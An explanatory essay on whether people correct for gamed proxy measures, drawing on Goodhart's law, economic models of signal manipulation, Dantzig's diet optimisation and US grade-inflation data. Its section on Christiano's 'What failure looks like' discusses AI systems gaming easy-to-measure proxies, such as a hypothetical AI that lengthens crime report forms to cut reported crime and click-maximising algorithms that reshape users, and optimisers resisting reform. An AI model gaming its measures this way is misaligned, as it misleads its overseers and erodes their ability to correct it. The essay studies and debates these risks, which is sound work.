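# When a gamed measure loses its value: does abandoning it correct the drift toward proxies?

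## The argument that gaming a measure limits itself

People cannot directly measure much of what they care about, such as how much a student has learned or how well an employee works. Instead they rely on something they can count or score, like a grade, a customer rating or the number of crimes that victims report. This quantity is called a proxy, and the thing it stands in for is the underlying good. Proxies are easy to collect and often accurate, and large organisations could hardly run without them. But people who gain from a high score have a reason to raise it, whether or not the underlying good improves.

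Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives a classroom example. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that the number of questions a student asks will count toward the grade. Learning is the underlying good, and the number of questions is the proxy. The number is also a signal, meaning evidence the teacher can use to judge how much each student is learning. It was a fair signal before the announcement, because students asked when they were curious or confused. Afterwards, a student who has understood nothing can earn marks by asking anything. This student is gaming the measure, which means raising the proxy in ways that do not raise the underlying good. A student who reads ahead to have something to ask also raises the proxy, but learns in the process, so this counts as productive effort. Manheim worries that the reward will mostly produce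 questions that disrupt the lesson, leaving the class worse off than if the teacher had never counted questions.

Two social scientists described this pattern independently in the 1970s. Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). Campbell's law, named after Donald Campbell, holds that when decisions about people depend on an indicator, those people will change their behaviour to exploit it and so corrupt it. The regularity in Goodhart's version can be real, just as asking questions did go with learning as long as nobody got marks for it. But *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularity depends on the institutions in force when the data were collected,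 so it may not outlast them.

Both laws concern the decline of the measure. Neither covers what its users do next, and an optimistic argument starts from there. A teacher who sees hands going up for no reason can stop counting hands. Spelled out, the argument has five links:

1. Gaming lowers the signal's informativeness, which is the share of the variation in the underlying good that the signal explains. Once everyone asks questions, the count no longer separates students who are learning from students who are not.
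2. The users of the signal notice.
3. They put less trust in it, meaning that they give it less weight in their decisions, or they drop it altogether. Either way gaming now pays less.
4. They find a better signal, a replacement measure. The teacher might talk to each student for five minutes.
5. The underlying good recovers, because effort that went into gaming goes back into learning.

The argument is appealing partly because the correction requires no regulator or goodwill. People who rely on a bad signal make bad decisions and suffer the consequences, so they have their own reason to abandon the signal. Employers are usually said to have done this when grades inflated, as is YouTube when it stopped optimising its recommendations for views and switched to watch time.

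The links are separate claims, however, and each can fail while the others hold. If every student adds ten pointless questions to the count, the differences between students stay the same, so the count is as informative as before and the teacher has no reason to react to the wasted hours. A teacher who looks only at the rising count may mistake it for success. One who does notice the problem may be unable to change the measure because a school rule fixes how marks are awarded. The five-minute conversation may reward confident talkers, and a class that has lost half a term may stay behind even after the teacher has found an excellent test. Even if each of the five links held four times in five, independently of the rest, all five would hold only about one time in three.

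### Christiano's "for a while"

Much of the explicit debate about this argument took place among people who study the risks of artificial intelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the pessimistic side in *What failure looks like* (2019). Part I concerns machine learning, in which a computer system improves by trying many strategies and doing more of what works. This suits any goal that someone can score easily over a short time. A system can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying messages and counting the results, but it cannot learn in the same way to help Bob work out whether Alice would help create the kind of society he wants, because no quick score exists for that. Among other examples, Christiano contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime. Institutions already favour the goals that are easy to measure, and he expects machine learning to widen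 the gap between those goals and the harder ones. Police forces, for instance, would reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, and would end up doing it by suppressing complaints and hiding failures.

Christiano accepts that people repair proxies. "For a while", he writes, they will cope by recognising the problems, "improving the proxies, and imposing ad-hoc restrictions" against abuse. He therefore accepts the middle steps of the optimist's argument, that users notice, react and find something better, but he disputes that this lasts.

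His main reason is that the process of repairing proxies will come to depend on a proxy of its own. As the system grows more complex, the repairs become too hard for people to reason through, so they leave those to trial and error as well. Trial and error needs a score, and that score is another proxy, perhaps one measured over a longer period. Nobody remains who compares any of the scores with the underlying good. He adds that the many optimisers that do well by the existing measures will oppose large-scale attempts at reform. He also doubts that people will agree at any clear moment that things have gone wrong, since for a time they really will be getting richer. A state that slowed down would fall behind its rivals, and looking prosperous is itself one of the easily measured goals.

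Christiano offers no data for this forecast, which also depends on a failure he considered avoidable. In the comments under his post, he wrote that in his median outcome people solve "intent alignment" (getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want) well enough to prevent a catastrophe.

Several commenters thought that the repairs would continue. Rohin Shah somewhat expected the problem to go away by default, because people could use more capable AI to improve their own reasoning. Carl Shulman argued that anyone with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to reverse harms like the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on Facebook. Another commenter replied that a somewhat aligned system may pursue the wrong goal when people ask it for the repair, so the plan is most plausible where people can check what the system proposes. If so,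 people with better tools would still need to be able to judge whether a result is good or only scores well.

To make the optimistic case concrete, Donald Hobson imagined an AI system that is given the task of reducing crime rates and makes the crime report form longer so that fewer people report crimes. He wrote that people would quickly realise what was going on, and that they would have to patch the system many times before it came up with a method they missed. Hobson meant this to be reassuring, and it is over a short period. It is less reassuring over a long one, because each patch removes only a trick that somebody noticed and leaves the unnoticed ones in place.

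The economist Robin Hanson objected on different grounds in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thought that Christiano's scenarios did not fit the large economic literature on agency, which studies situations where one party acts on behalf of another who cannot fully monitor it. His example, quoted in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019), is a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs agents to manage a kingdom. Hanson thought it far from obvious that the child does worse, on average, by choosing more capable agents, and suspected that the child does better. He read Christiano as predicting an enormous growth in agency rents, the gains that agents keep for themselves because nobody can monitor them properly. According to *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Christiano did not think that his scenario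 implied this. In any case, Hanson's example does not show self-correction, because the child may prosper under a clever regent without ever finding out how much the regent takes.

### Dantzig's diet

Grue_Slinky, a user of the forum LessWrong, gave a more direct answer based on historical precedent in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* (2019). When people acquire a powerful new method for solving problems, Grue_Slinky argues, they apply it everywhere, quickly notice where it fails to solve the problem they actually have, and then use it only where it works. This exploration rarely does large-scale harm. The post's main example is a diet. Another is computers, which people have used for decades without giving up on love or justice just because nobody can compute them.

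The mathematician George Dantzig devised the simplex algorithm in 1947. It solves linear programming problems, which involve maximizing or minimizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. One of its first tests was to find the cheapest diet that met nine nutritional requirements from a list of 77 foods, a problem the economist George Stigler had already attacked by hand. According to Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025), Stigler noted that professional dieticians' cheap diets cost two or three times as much as his because they allowed for taste, variety and custom, and he warned that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone".

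In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) describes how he let a computer choose his meals in the early 1950s, after his doctor told him to lose weight. He wanted to feel as full as possible on fewer than 1,500 calories a day. Fullness is hard to measure, so he used a proxy, the weight of each food minus the weight of the water in it. If x is the amount of a food and c is its dry weight per unit, the program had to maximize the sum of c·x over more than 500 foods, subject to the calorie limit and the nutritional requirements. The first optimal diet looked a little odd but conceivable, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source had listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so the program counted its entire weight toward fullness.

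Dantzig struck vinegar off the list. The next day's diet included 200 bouillon cubes. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor replied that they didn't need one, since most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day. The diet then included two pounds of bran a day, and after he capped the bran, it included two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead. His wife Anne then put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

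For the optimist, this case shows nearly the whole chain in under a week. The proxy stopped tracking the good, and the user noticed at once. He stopped relying on it, found something better, and got the good he wanted, with no harm beyond one mouthful of brine.

The replies under the critique question whether the case generalises. One commenter pointed out that in Christiano's scenario AI is responsible for a very large part of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent, and that history offers little precedent for this. Another made what seems the decisive point, that Dantzig could ignore his computer's advice, so exploring what the method could do carried almost no risk. A system that acts by itself can do something unexpected before anyone has looked at the output, and its mistakes may be much subtler than recommending 500 gallons of vinegar. That commenter cited the AI researcher Stuart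 Russell, who holds that social media algorithms which maximise clicks have learned to change their users into people whose clicks are easier to predict. The commenter also reported a reply from Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, that the company had changed this some time before. If LeCun was right, this was a case of correction, but it came only after the system had been used on real people.

Dantzig's own account supports the second reply and extends it. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought the plan was crazy, because people in their field solved models "for others to follow, not for ourselves". As Fulkerson's joke suggests, the case was unusual because Dantzig chose the proxy, read the results and would have had to eat the diet himself, and he needed nobody's permission to stop. His own taste and his wife's opinion also gave him an independent check, a way of judging the same good that carried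 no reward for a high score. Finally, nobody was trying to get vinegar back onto the list once it had been removed, whereas students who lose one easy source of marks tend to look for the next.

The critique also simplifies the ending. Anne had been studying the menus and found "some good ideas there", which she used, whereas in the critique's version none of the computed diets worked and Dantzig fell back on common sense. The computation was still useful as a source of suggestions once nobody had to obey it. A person's judgement replaced it as the guide to dinner after three repairs to the formula had each produced a new absurdity.

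Noticing the problem does little when people, unlike Dantzig, are not free to stop. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asks why a society that saw the drift toward proxies might still fail to reverse it, and imagines the head of a police department who realises that minimising reported crime has perverse results. The obvious remedy would raise the department's reported crime, and the chief's career depends on that number. So the chief carries on, despite understanding the problem as well as Dantzig understood his. Clarke also considers cases in which people cannot agree that there is a problem, because every figure they can easily define is improving.

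### Restored information and a restored good

Dantzig's story is a poor guide to other cases for one more reason. When he replaced the formula with Anne's judgement, he got a better guide to what he should eat and also lost the weight. In most of the cases that people care about, the user's information, meaning how well the signal in use tells good from bad, can change separately from the underlying good, meaning how much learning or safety there is.

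Suppose that three students would normally have learned 80, 70 and 60 per cent of a course, but after a term of pointless questions they have learned 60, 50 and 40. The teacher then stops counting questions and sets an exam that measures learning perfectly. The exam explains all of the variation between the students, so it is as informative as possible. Average learning has still fallen from 70 per cent to 50, but informativeness depends on the differences between students, so a fall that affects them all equally does not change it.

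The exam may bring learning back up the following term if students have to study to do well in it, but users do not always consider what a replacement rewards when they choose it. Someone who only wants to know which of the three students is the most able could use an aptitude test. It might predict their later performance well, but it would give none of them a reason to study. The test would then solve the user's problem without restoring the learning that others may have wanted.

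If the teacher instead drops the count and puts nothing in its place, the pointless questions stop and the class may learn as much as it ever did, but the teacher knows less than before about who is learning. So evidence that users have moved to a better signal supports the first four links of the optimistic argument and leaves the fifth open. A city that finds its police discouraging victims from reporting crimes can use a household survey to learn roughly how much crime it has. To find out whether crime falls afterwards, it has to keep running the survey and not let the police chief's bonus depend on the results.

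## How gaming and trust settle against each other

The middle steps of the optimistic argument form a feedback loop, in which gaming lowers trust and lower trust makes gaming less rewarding. Economists have modeled how far gaming and trust fall before they level off, and usually a good deal of gaming remains at that point. In one case the loop never starts, because everyone can game a signal without making it less informative to its users.

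The economist Michael Spence described this case in 1973, with schooling as the signal. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to employers and an unproductive one is worth 1, employers cannot tell them apart, and schooling teaches neither anything useful. The effort of a year of school is equivalent to losing 1 in pay for the unproductive worker, but only 0.5 for the productive one. If employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of schooling and 1 to everyone else, the unproductive worker stays out because the effort, at 1.5, exceeds the extra pay of 1, while the productive worker enrols because the effort is only 0.75. Employers can then infer productivity from schooling without error, although school has made nobody more productive. The same reasoning works with many levels of productivity, as long as more productive workers always find an extra year easier. Nearly everyone then gets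 more schooling than they otherwise would, and employers can still work out what each worker is worth.

All this schooling is gaming, but it never misleads employers, so they have no reason to trust it less. Frankel and Kartik (2021) point out in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that employers could not judge workers more accurately by using the signal in any other way. Workers can therefore go on wasting years indefinitely, just as a whole class can go on spending hours on pointless questions.

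Uniform inflation is no longer harmless when the scale has a maximum. If coaching adds 20 marks each to three students who would otherwise score 70, 85 and 95 out of 100, they score 90, 100 and 100, and the mark no longer separates the best two. Frankel and Kartik mention this kind of loss, but they focus mostly on a more general one.

### People who differ in gaming ability

Users of a measure lose information when some people are better at gaming it than others. Suppose Ana would score 70 on an admissions test without any preparation, and Ben would score 60. Ana gains two marks from a free practice book, and Ben gains 15 from a coach his parents pay for. A college that sees 72 and 75 will rank Ben first. Knowing that the average candidate gained eight or nine marks from preparation does not help the college, because it cannot tell how many each candidate gained.

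*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this situation. People in the model differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can go beyond that action. The score reflects both. As the stakes rise, or the score becomes easier to manipulate, it becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions. For example, when more depends on a test, the scores reflect coaching more and are a less reliable measure of who is good at the subject.

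A signal's accuracy therefore also depends on who else uses it. If employers start asking for the admissions test score, it becomes worth more to candidates, who prepare harder for it, and the college learns less from it. The employers' gain comes partly from the college's loss, and nothing makes them take that loss into account. Frankel and Kartik call this an externality, the economist's term for a harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. This suggests that an accurate signal is at risk of becoming less accurate, because its accuracy attracts more users.

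### Where trust comes to rest

The 2021 paper puts trust into the model explicitly. A person's score is

x = η + mβγ

In this formula, x is the score the user sees. The natural action, η (eta), is also the underlying good the user wants to know about. Gaming ability is γ (gamma), and m is how easily anyone can manipulate the score, or how much is at stake. Trust is β (beta). If one person scores a point higher than another, the user treats that person as β points better.

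The second term comes from how much the person being judged chooses to game. Adding b points by gaming brings a reward of βb and costs b²/(2mγ), so each point costs more than the one before. The person games until the cost of a little more, b/(mγ), equals the reward for it, β, which gives b = mβγ. People therefore game in proportion to how much users trust the score, and those with high gaming ability respond the most.

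Users can now collect scores, compare them with the underlying good, and work out how much trust the scores deserve. The arithmetic is short if natural actions have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to gaming ability. Write k for m multiplied by the standard deviation of γ. Gaming then adds k²β² to the variance of the scores, which becomes 1 + k²β². The line that best predicts η from x has a slope of 1/(1 + k²β²), and the share of the variation in η that the score explains is also 1/(1 + k²β²). Users have no reason to change their trust when it already equals this slope:

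β = 1/(1 + k²β²)

Frankel and Kartik call this the fixed point. The right-hand side is also the score's informativeness, so trust equals informativeness at this point. If users' trust in the score is 0.68 there, the score explains 68 per cent of the variation in what they care about.

The number k measures how exposed the score is to gaming. It is how far gaming would spread people's scores apart if users trusted the score completely, compared with a natural spread of 1. Solving the equation for several values of k gives these figures, which are arithmetic from the model and describe no real test:

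| Exposure to gaming (k) | Trust and informativeness at the fixed point | Spread of gaming at the fixed point (kβ) | Informativeness if users trusted fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.01 |

Falling trust does limit gaming, as the optimist claims. At k = 10, complete trust would produce gaming with a spread of 10, making the score nearly worthless. When users adjust their trust, the spread falls to 2, and the score still explains a fifth of the variation in what they want to know.

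But the loop slows gaming without ending it. Between k = 1 and k = 10, trust falls from 0.68 to 0.20, while the spread of gaming rises from 0.68 to 2.0. For large k, the spread grows roughly with the cube root of k, so making a score eight times as exposed roughly doubles the spread. Gaming cannot vanish at the fixed point, because the score would then be fully informative, users would trust it fully, and gaming would be worthwhile again. For the same reason, users in the model never abandon the score. A score that explains 20 per cent of the variation is still better than none, so users who have nothing else will keep using it.

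The table also shows how much additional users reduce a test's informativeness. Suppose a college is the only user of a test with k = 1, and then an employer who trusts the score just as much starts using it too, which doubles what a high score is worth. This has the same effect as doubling m, so k becomes 2. The test's informativeness for the college falls from 68 to 50 per cent, even though the college has changed nothing.

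### Getting there by trial and error

Users adjust their trust according to how well the signal has worked, rather than by solving for the fixed point. Suppose that in each round they set their trust to the level the last round's data support, and that people then adapt their gaming fully to the new level. At k = 1, users who begin with full trust find that the data support only 0.5. They lower their trust to 0.5, people game less, and the next data support 0.8. The following rounds give 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and the swings die out around 0.68.

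At k = 3 the swings in trust never die out. Full trust leads to so much gaming that the data then justify a trust of only 0.10. When users cut their trust to that level, hardly anyone games the score, and the data justify a trust of 0.92. In the long run trust alternates between 0.87 and 0.13 without reaching the fixed point at 0.40. Users rely heavily on the score in rounds when it explains only 13 per cent of the variation, and barely use it when it explains 87 per cent.

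Near the fixed point, errors in trust switch between shrinking and growing at k = 2. If trust is slightly too high, the next estimate is too low by 2(1 − β) times that error, where β is trust at the fixed point. Successive errors therefore shrink when β is above one half and grow when it is below, and β equals one half when k = 2.

These swings make users' estimates much less accurate. If error is the average squared gap between the user's estimate and the underlying good, a user who ignores the score and treats everybody as average has an error of 1. Users who stay at the fixed point for k = 3 have an error of about 0.60. Users who swing between 0.87 and 0.13 have an average error of about 3.0, so they would do much better to ignore the score.

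Whether real users behave like this depends on how abruptly they react. If they move only halfway toward each new estimate, trust settles close to 0.40 within three or four rounds when k = 3, and it also settles when k = 10. Employers with long memories and fixed hiring habits probably resemble these slower users. In this respect, reacting slowly can make the correction work better, even though it looks like a failure to correct.

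Researchers in machine learning study the same process under the name performative prediction, where a model's predictions change the behaviour they are meant to predict. For example, a bank might retrain its credit model every year on borrowers who have adapted to the previous model. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model within a small number of rounds if the measure of error is mathematically well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. It also gives a toy case with no stable model, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the proof's assumptions fails. Self-correction by trial and error is therefore most dependable where people react least to the measure, which is also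 where there is less gaming to correct.

### Why users trust the signal too much

At the fixed point, users give the score exactly the weight it deserves, but Frankel and Kartik prove that they would make better decisions by giving it less. In their example with k = 1, the fixed point is at 0.68 and the best level of trust is 0.59. Lowering trust to that level reduces the error, as measured above, from 0.318 to 0.289, or by about 9 per cent.

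The improvement is possible because error can arise in two ways: the score may contain too little information, or the user may give the wrong weight to the information it contains. At the fixed point the weight is right, so the whole error of 0.318 comes from missing information. If the user lowers trust slightly, to 0.65, gaming falls and the error from missing information drops to 0.297. The weight is now a little too low for the data, but this adds an error of only 0.004. A small departure from the right weight adds almost no error, while even a small cut in trust reduces gaming. As trust falls further, each cut adds more error from underweighting the score, until at 0.59 the added error cancels the gain from less gaming.

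To get this benefit, the user has to give the score less weight than the data seem to justify. When trust is 0.59, the score explains 74 per cent of the variation, and anyone who analyses the data will report that the user is trusting it too little. If the user then raises trust, people game more, and trust drifts back to 0.68. The user must therefore be able to commit to a rule. Frankel and Kartik think a dominant search engine could do this by giving the web page features that site owners can manipulate less weight than the current data would justify, and that Amazon could do the same with customer reviews.

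Users who compete with one another cannot hold their trust in a measure below the level where it otherwise settles. Suppose every college has agreed to trust the admissions test at 0.59. A single small college's policy hardly affects how hard candidates prepare, so scores stay relatively clean if it breaks the agreement and trusts them at 0.74. Its error falls from 0.289 to 0.258, and it picks better students than its rivals. Every other college has the same incentive, and once they all act on it, trust returns to 0.68 and every college's error is 0.318, compared with 0.289 under the agreement. Frankel and Kartik suggest that admissions may become less accurate as the college sector becomes more competitive, and that their result could guide government intervention or collusion.

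This complicates the optimistic argument, which relies on users to correct the signal out of self-interest. Self-interested users do lower their trust from 1 to 0.68, which brings most of the benefit, because at k = 1 users who trust the score fully have an error of 1, as bad as ignoring it. But self-interest also keeps them from lowering their trust further. The gain they miss is modest in this example and shrinks to about 4 per cent at k = 10.

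Gaming can be much more extensive when the people who game most have the least to offer. Sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products, so quality and gaming ability may be negatively correlated among sellers. Gaming then raises bad sellers' ratings toward those of good sellers. Each remaining point of difference represents a larger difference in quality, so users are right to give it more weight. That makes fake reviews more profitable, which narrows the gap further.

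With a correlation of −0.8 and k = 0.4, the model's equations give a trust of 1.33 at the fixed point, above the level of 1 that was appropriate before anyone gamed. Users in this case trust the gamed ratings more, contrary to the third link of the optimistic argument, even though the ratings now explain only 76 per cent of the variation in quality instead of all of it. If the platform kept trust at 1, the ratings would explain 89 per cent and its error would fall by about a third, from 0.24 to 0.16. Frankel and Kartik show that in the most extreme version the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the ratings, while the best fixed rule is nearly perfect.

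*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), a machine-learning paper, gives a similar example, in which the only stable model has the largest possible error once people have reacted to it. This can happen even when retraining reliably converges. Frankel and Kartik's fixed points are never that bad, since they always beat ignoring the score. Even so, when the estimates stop moving, a user learns only that the process has ended, and the rule may still be far from the best one available.

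Users who can't make themselves ignore good evidence can sometimes arrange not to receive it. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) analyses decision-makers who deliberately limit what they can observe about the people who send them signals. In a large class of situations with two possible decisions, such as hiring or not hiring, this works as well as full commitment. An employer who asks a university to report only whether a candidate passed cannot reward a few extra marks. An intermediary can also underweight the evidence before users see it. The economist Ian Ball has studied scores of this kind, where the intermediary commits to a formula and users respond to the score as they like. For instance, a credit score could give more weight to the length of a borrower's credit history and less to how much of the available credit the borrower is using this month, if the history is harder to manipulate.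 Somebody has to set up either arrangement, so the correction no longer happens by itself.

### Cleaning the metric

Users can try to make a metric harder to game instead of changing how much they trust it. For example, an examiner can replace predictable questions, or a platform can delete some of its fake reviews. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that whether this reduces gaming depends on how the market turns evaluations into rewards.

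In some markets, evaluations set prices, as when a better score brings a higher wage or a cheaper loan. Partly cleaning a metric in these markets increases gaming if gameable differences dominate the metric to begin with. People become less able to move the metric, but those setting prices trust it more, and the second effect is larger. In other markets, evaluations assign a fixed number of places by rank, such as seats at a college. Cleaning the metric in these markets always reduces gaming on average.

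A simplified calculation, not Gans and Kominers's own model, shows how both results can arise. Suppose teachers mark a coursework portfolio partly on its substance and partly on its presentation. Substance is the underlying good and has a standard deviation of 1 across students. Students differ in presentation even when nothing depends on it, and any of them can improve it with effort. Let s be the standard deviation that presentation contributes to the mark, so that cleaning the metric lowers s. The appropriate trust in the mark is then 1/(1 + s²).

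A unit of effort on presentation raises the mark by s. If an employer sets pay according to the mark, that effort raises pay by s multiplied by trust, or s/(1 + s²). If a college gives its places to the students with the highest marks, the reward depends on how many others a student overtakes with a given improvement, rather than on trust. That number depends on how widely the marks are spread, so the reward is proportional to s/√(1 + s²).

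| Weight of presentation in the mark (s) | Trust | Reward for a unit of gaming when the mark sets pay | Reward for a unit of gaming when rank decides places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The size of the prizes is arbitrary, so only changes within a column are meaningful. Where the mark sets pay, cutting the weight of presentation from 3 to 1 raises the reward for gaming from 0.30 to 0.50. The teachers have to cut the weight below one third before the reward falls below its starting level. They are still right to start, because the mark becomes more informative with each cut. But students spend more effort on presentation for a while, and teachers who judged the reform by that effort might abandon it halfway.

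The last column shows a different weakness in the optimistic argument. When the mark sets pay, a badly contaminated mark is trusted very little, so gaming it earns almost nothing. This self-limiting loop is missing when rank decides who gets a fixed number of places. At s = 10 the mark is nearly worthless as evidence, yet the reward for gaming is at its highest, because the college still has to fill its seats and does so from the top of the list. Even if colleges know the ranking is poor, candidates have a strong incentive to raise their rank as long as colleges use it.

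Different assumptions about when gameable differences arise explain why Gans and Kominers's result for prices may seem to conflict with the table of fixed points above, in which a lower k always goes with a smaller spread of gaming. Frankel and Kartik's model is also about prices, in the sense that the reward moves with the user's estimate and nobody competes for a limited number of places. But in the simplified calculation, students vary in presentation before anyone rewards it. In Frankel and Kartik's model, scores reflect only natural actions when trust is zero, and gameable differences appear only as people respond to trust. If trust falls, the contamination shrinks too, so trust never sinks as low as in the portfolio example and has less room to jump when someone cleans the metric.

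The older model does produce something close to the newer result if a reform narrows the differences in gaming ability but leaves gaming as easy as before. Free coaching for every candidate might do this. Suppose it lowers k from 10 to 1 without changing the average gaming ability. Trust rises from 0.20 to 0.68, and since people game in proportion to trust, the average amount of gaming more than triples. The college gets a much better signal, but the candidates spend far more time on practice tests. If coaching made everyone's gaming ability equal, the result would resemble schooling in Spence's model, with a perfectly informative score and much wasted effort.

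### An exam in Brazil and the limits of the models

The prediction that higher stakes make a score less informative has failed at least one direct test. In *Stakes and Signals*, Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024) studied a standardized test in Brazil that similar students took either as a school accountability exam, with little at stake for the student, or as an exam that decided admission to the country's top universities. Higher stakes widened the gap in scores between students from rich and poor families, as one would expect if richer students prepared more. But the scores also became better predictors of how students did at college.

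A link between wealth and academic preparation cannot explain this within the model. If richer students are both better prepared and better coached, natural action and gaming ability are positively correlated, and more manipulation then always makes the score less informative about the natural action. One explanation is that colleges also care about what the model calls gaming ability, since a student who can prepare well for an entrance exam may also be able to prepare well for later exams. Frankel and Kartik allow for this in an extension where the user wants to predict a mixture of the two traits. When the traits are uncorrelated and m = 1, their formula implies that if gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of the mixture, the user should trust the score more than at the fixed point, rather than less. Another possibility, outside the model, is that some students do not try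 very hard on a test that does not count.

The Brazilian result is consistent with the mechanism, since a college interested only in natural ability might still have found the high-stakes score less useful. But it does mean that we cannot infer a loss of information from test preparation alone. Gans and Kominers likewise find that gaming sometimes sorts people into places better, depending on how the value of the prizes changes from one rank to the next, and that a perfectly clean metric is then not the best one for sorting.

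Frankel and Kartik's main model treats everything people do to raise their scores as useless, although some preparation teaches students something. Both papers evaluate a metric by how much people game it and how accurately it sorts them, so their results do not show whether anyone ends up learning more. Both also consider only a single metric, which users can trust more or less, or clean up, but cannot replace with another.

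The fixed point also requires users to learn how much trust the current scores deserve, which they can do only if they eventually observe the underlying good. In the model, they observe it for everyone in every round. But an employer sees how well people work only after hiring them, often years after they earned their grades, and never sees the work of applicants it rejected.

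## Whether employers abandoned inflated grades

Grades rose at some prominent American colleges, and many employers stopped screening by them. This is the standard example of a measure that corrected itself, but it is much less clear that employers stopped because grades rose, or that they found anything better.

### What inflation does to a grade

US colleges summarise a student's marks as a grade point average, or GPA, in which an A usually counts as 4.0 and a B as 3.0. Harvard's average GPA rose from about 2.7 in 1960 to 3.4 in 2000. A's made up 24 per cent of the college's grades in 2005, 40 per cent in 2015 and 60 per cent in 2025, according to the Miami Herald. The share then fell from 60.2 to 53.4 per cent in the autumn of 2025 (Bilger, 2026, *Harvard gives fewer As after report exposed massive grade inflation*). The faculty has since voted to cap A's from 2027.

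A rise in grades is inflation only if students have not improved as much. When they have not, teachers and colleges are mostly the ones raising the proxy. *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation* (Chan, Li and Suen, 2005) models why a college would do this. Employers cannot tell whether a college that gives many A's has many good students or just grades leniently, so the college can help its mediocre students by giving some of them A's, though this harms its good students somewhat. Once one college does this, others find it easier to pass off their own mediocre students as good. Grades become less informative and the colleges end up worse off, but none of them can credibly promise to grade honestly.

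As with coached test scores, the damage comes from the top of the scale and from differences between colleges. *Dynamic Estimation of the Incentive Schemes and Signalling Costs of Grade Inflation* (2024) points out that a GPA of 4.0 that once marked the best 5 per cent of students might now mark the best 10 per cent. Harvard's shares of A grades illustrate the effect on an employer looking for the top tenth of students. If A's always go to the best students, 42 per cent of A students are in the top tenth when 24 per cent of grades are A's, but only 17 per cent are when 60 per cent of grades are A's.

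The same change makes the lack of an A more informative, since it now places a student in the bottom 40 per cent rather than just outside the top quarter. If ability follows a bell curve, knowing only whether a student got an A explains about 53 per cent of the variation in ability when 24 per cent of students get one, and about 62 per cent when 60 per cent do. The full scale still loses information as fewer students get B's and C's, but an employer trying to avoid weak candidates loses less than one looking for the best.

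Grade inflation does a separate kind of harm when it differs between colleges. Between 1980 and 2000 the average grade rose from about 3.05 to 3.41 at Harvard and stayed near 3.27 at MIT. An employer who compared applicants from the two by GPA alone would have increasingly favored Harvard graduates over those years, even if the students hadn't changed. The college in the earlier example made a similar mistake when it ranked a coached applicant above a better one.

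The best-known attempt to measure whether grades had become less informative found little loss, although all this makes one likely. *Is the Sky Falling?*, by Evangeleen Pattison, Eric Grodsky and Chandra Muller, used four nationally representative samples of students from 1972 onwards. They reported that grades had risen at high schools but fallen at four-year colleges, and that high grades were associated with prestigious jobs and higher salaries about as strongly as before. Inside Higher Ed quoted a writer on grade inflation who said the paper's numbers and analysis were both wrong.

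Even if the numbers are right, they don't show whether grades are still informative. Some employers consider grades when filling prestigious jobs, so a steady link between grades and those jobs could mean either that grades are still informative or that employers kept trusting them after they stopped being so. A study comparing people's grades with how well they work could distinguish the two explanations. The paper also appeared in 2013, before much of the rise in Harvard's grades.

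### How many employers still screen by GPA

Press reports usually attribute changes in how employers use grades to grade inflation at colleges. Axios' *Harvard votes on limiting "A" grades* (2026), for instance, states that the rise in A's and B's at elite universities has weakened the GPA as a screening tool. The main evidence on what employers do comes from the National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE), a US membership body for college careers offices and recruiters. Each autumn and spring, it surveys employers about their plans for the next graduating class.

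| Graduating class | Share screening by GPA in NACE's published series | Other NACE figure for the same class |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 73.3% | |
| 2020 | 63.0% | |
| 2021 | 56.6% (spring) | |
| 2022 | 46.3% (autumn) | 43.5% (spring) |
| 2023 | 37.0% | 39% (spring) |
| 2024 | 38.3% | |
| 2025 | 38.1% (spring) | 46% or 47% (autumn) |
| 2026 | 42% (autumn) | |

The two figures for 2025 come from different surveys. NACE's *Job Outlook 2025* (2024) reports 47 per cent from a survey in August and September 2024. Gatta's *Nearly Two-Thirds of Employers Use Skills-based Hiring Practices for New Entry-level Hires* (2024) gives 46 per cent for the same survey, presumably because of rounding. NACE's *Job Outlook 2025 Spring Update* (2025) reports 38.1 per cent from a second survey in February and March 2025. Its headline, that fewer than 40 per cent of employers had screened by GPA for three years running,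 is true only if one leaves out the autumn result.

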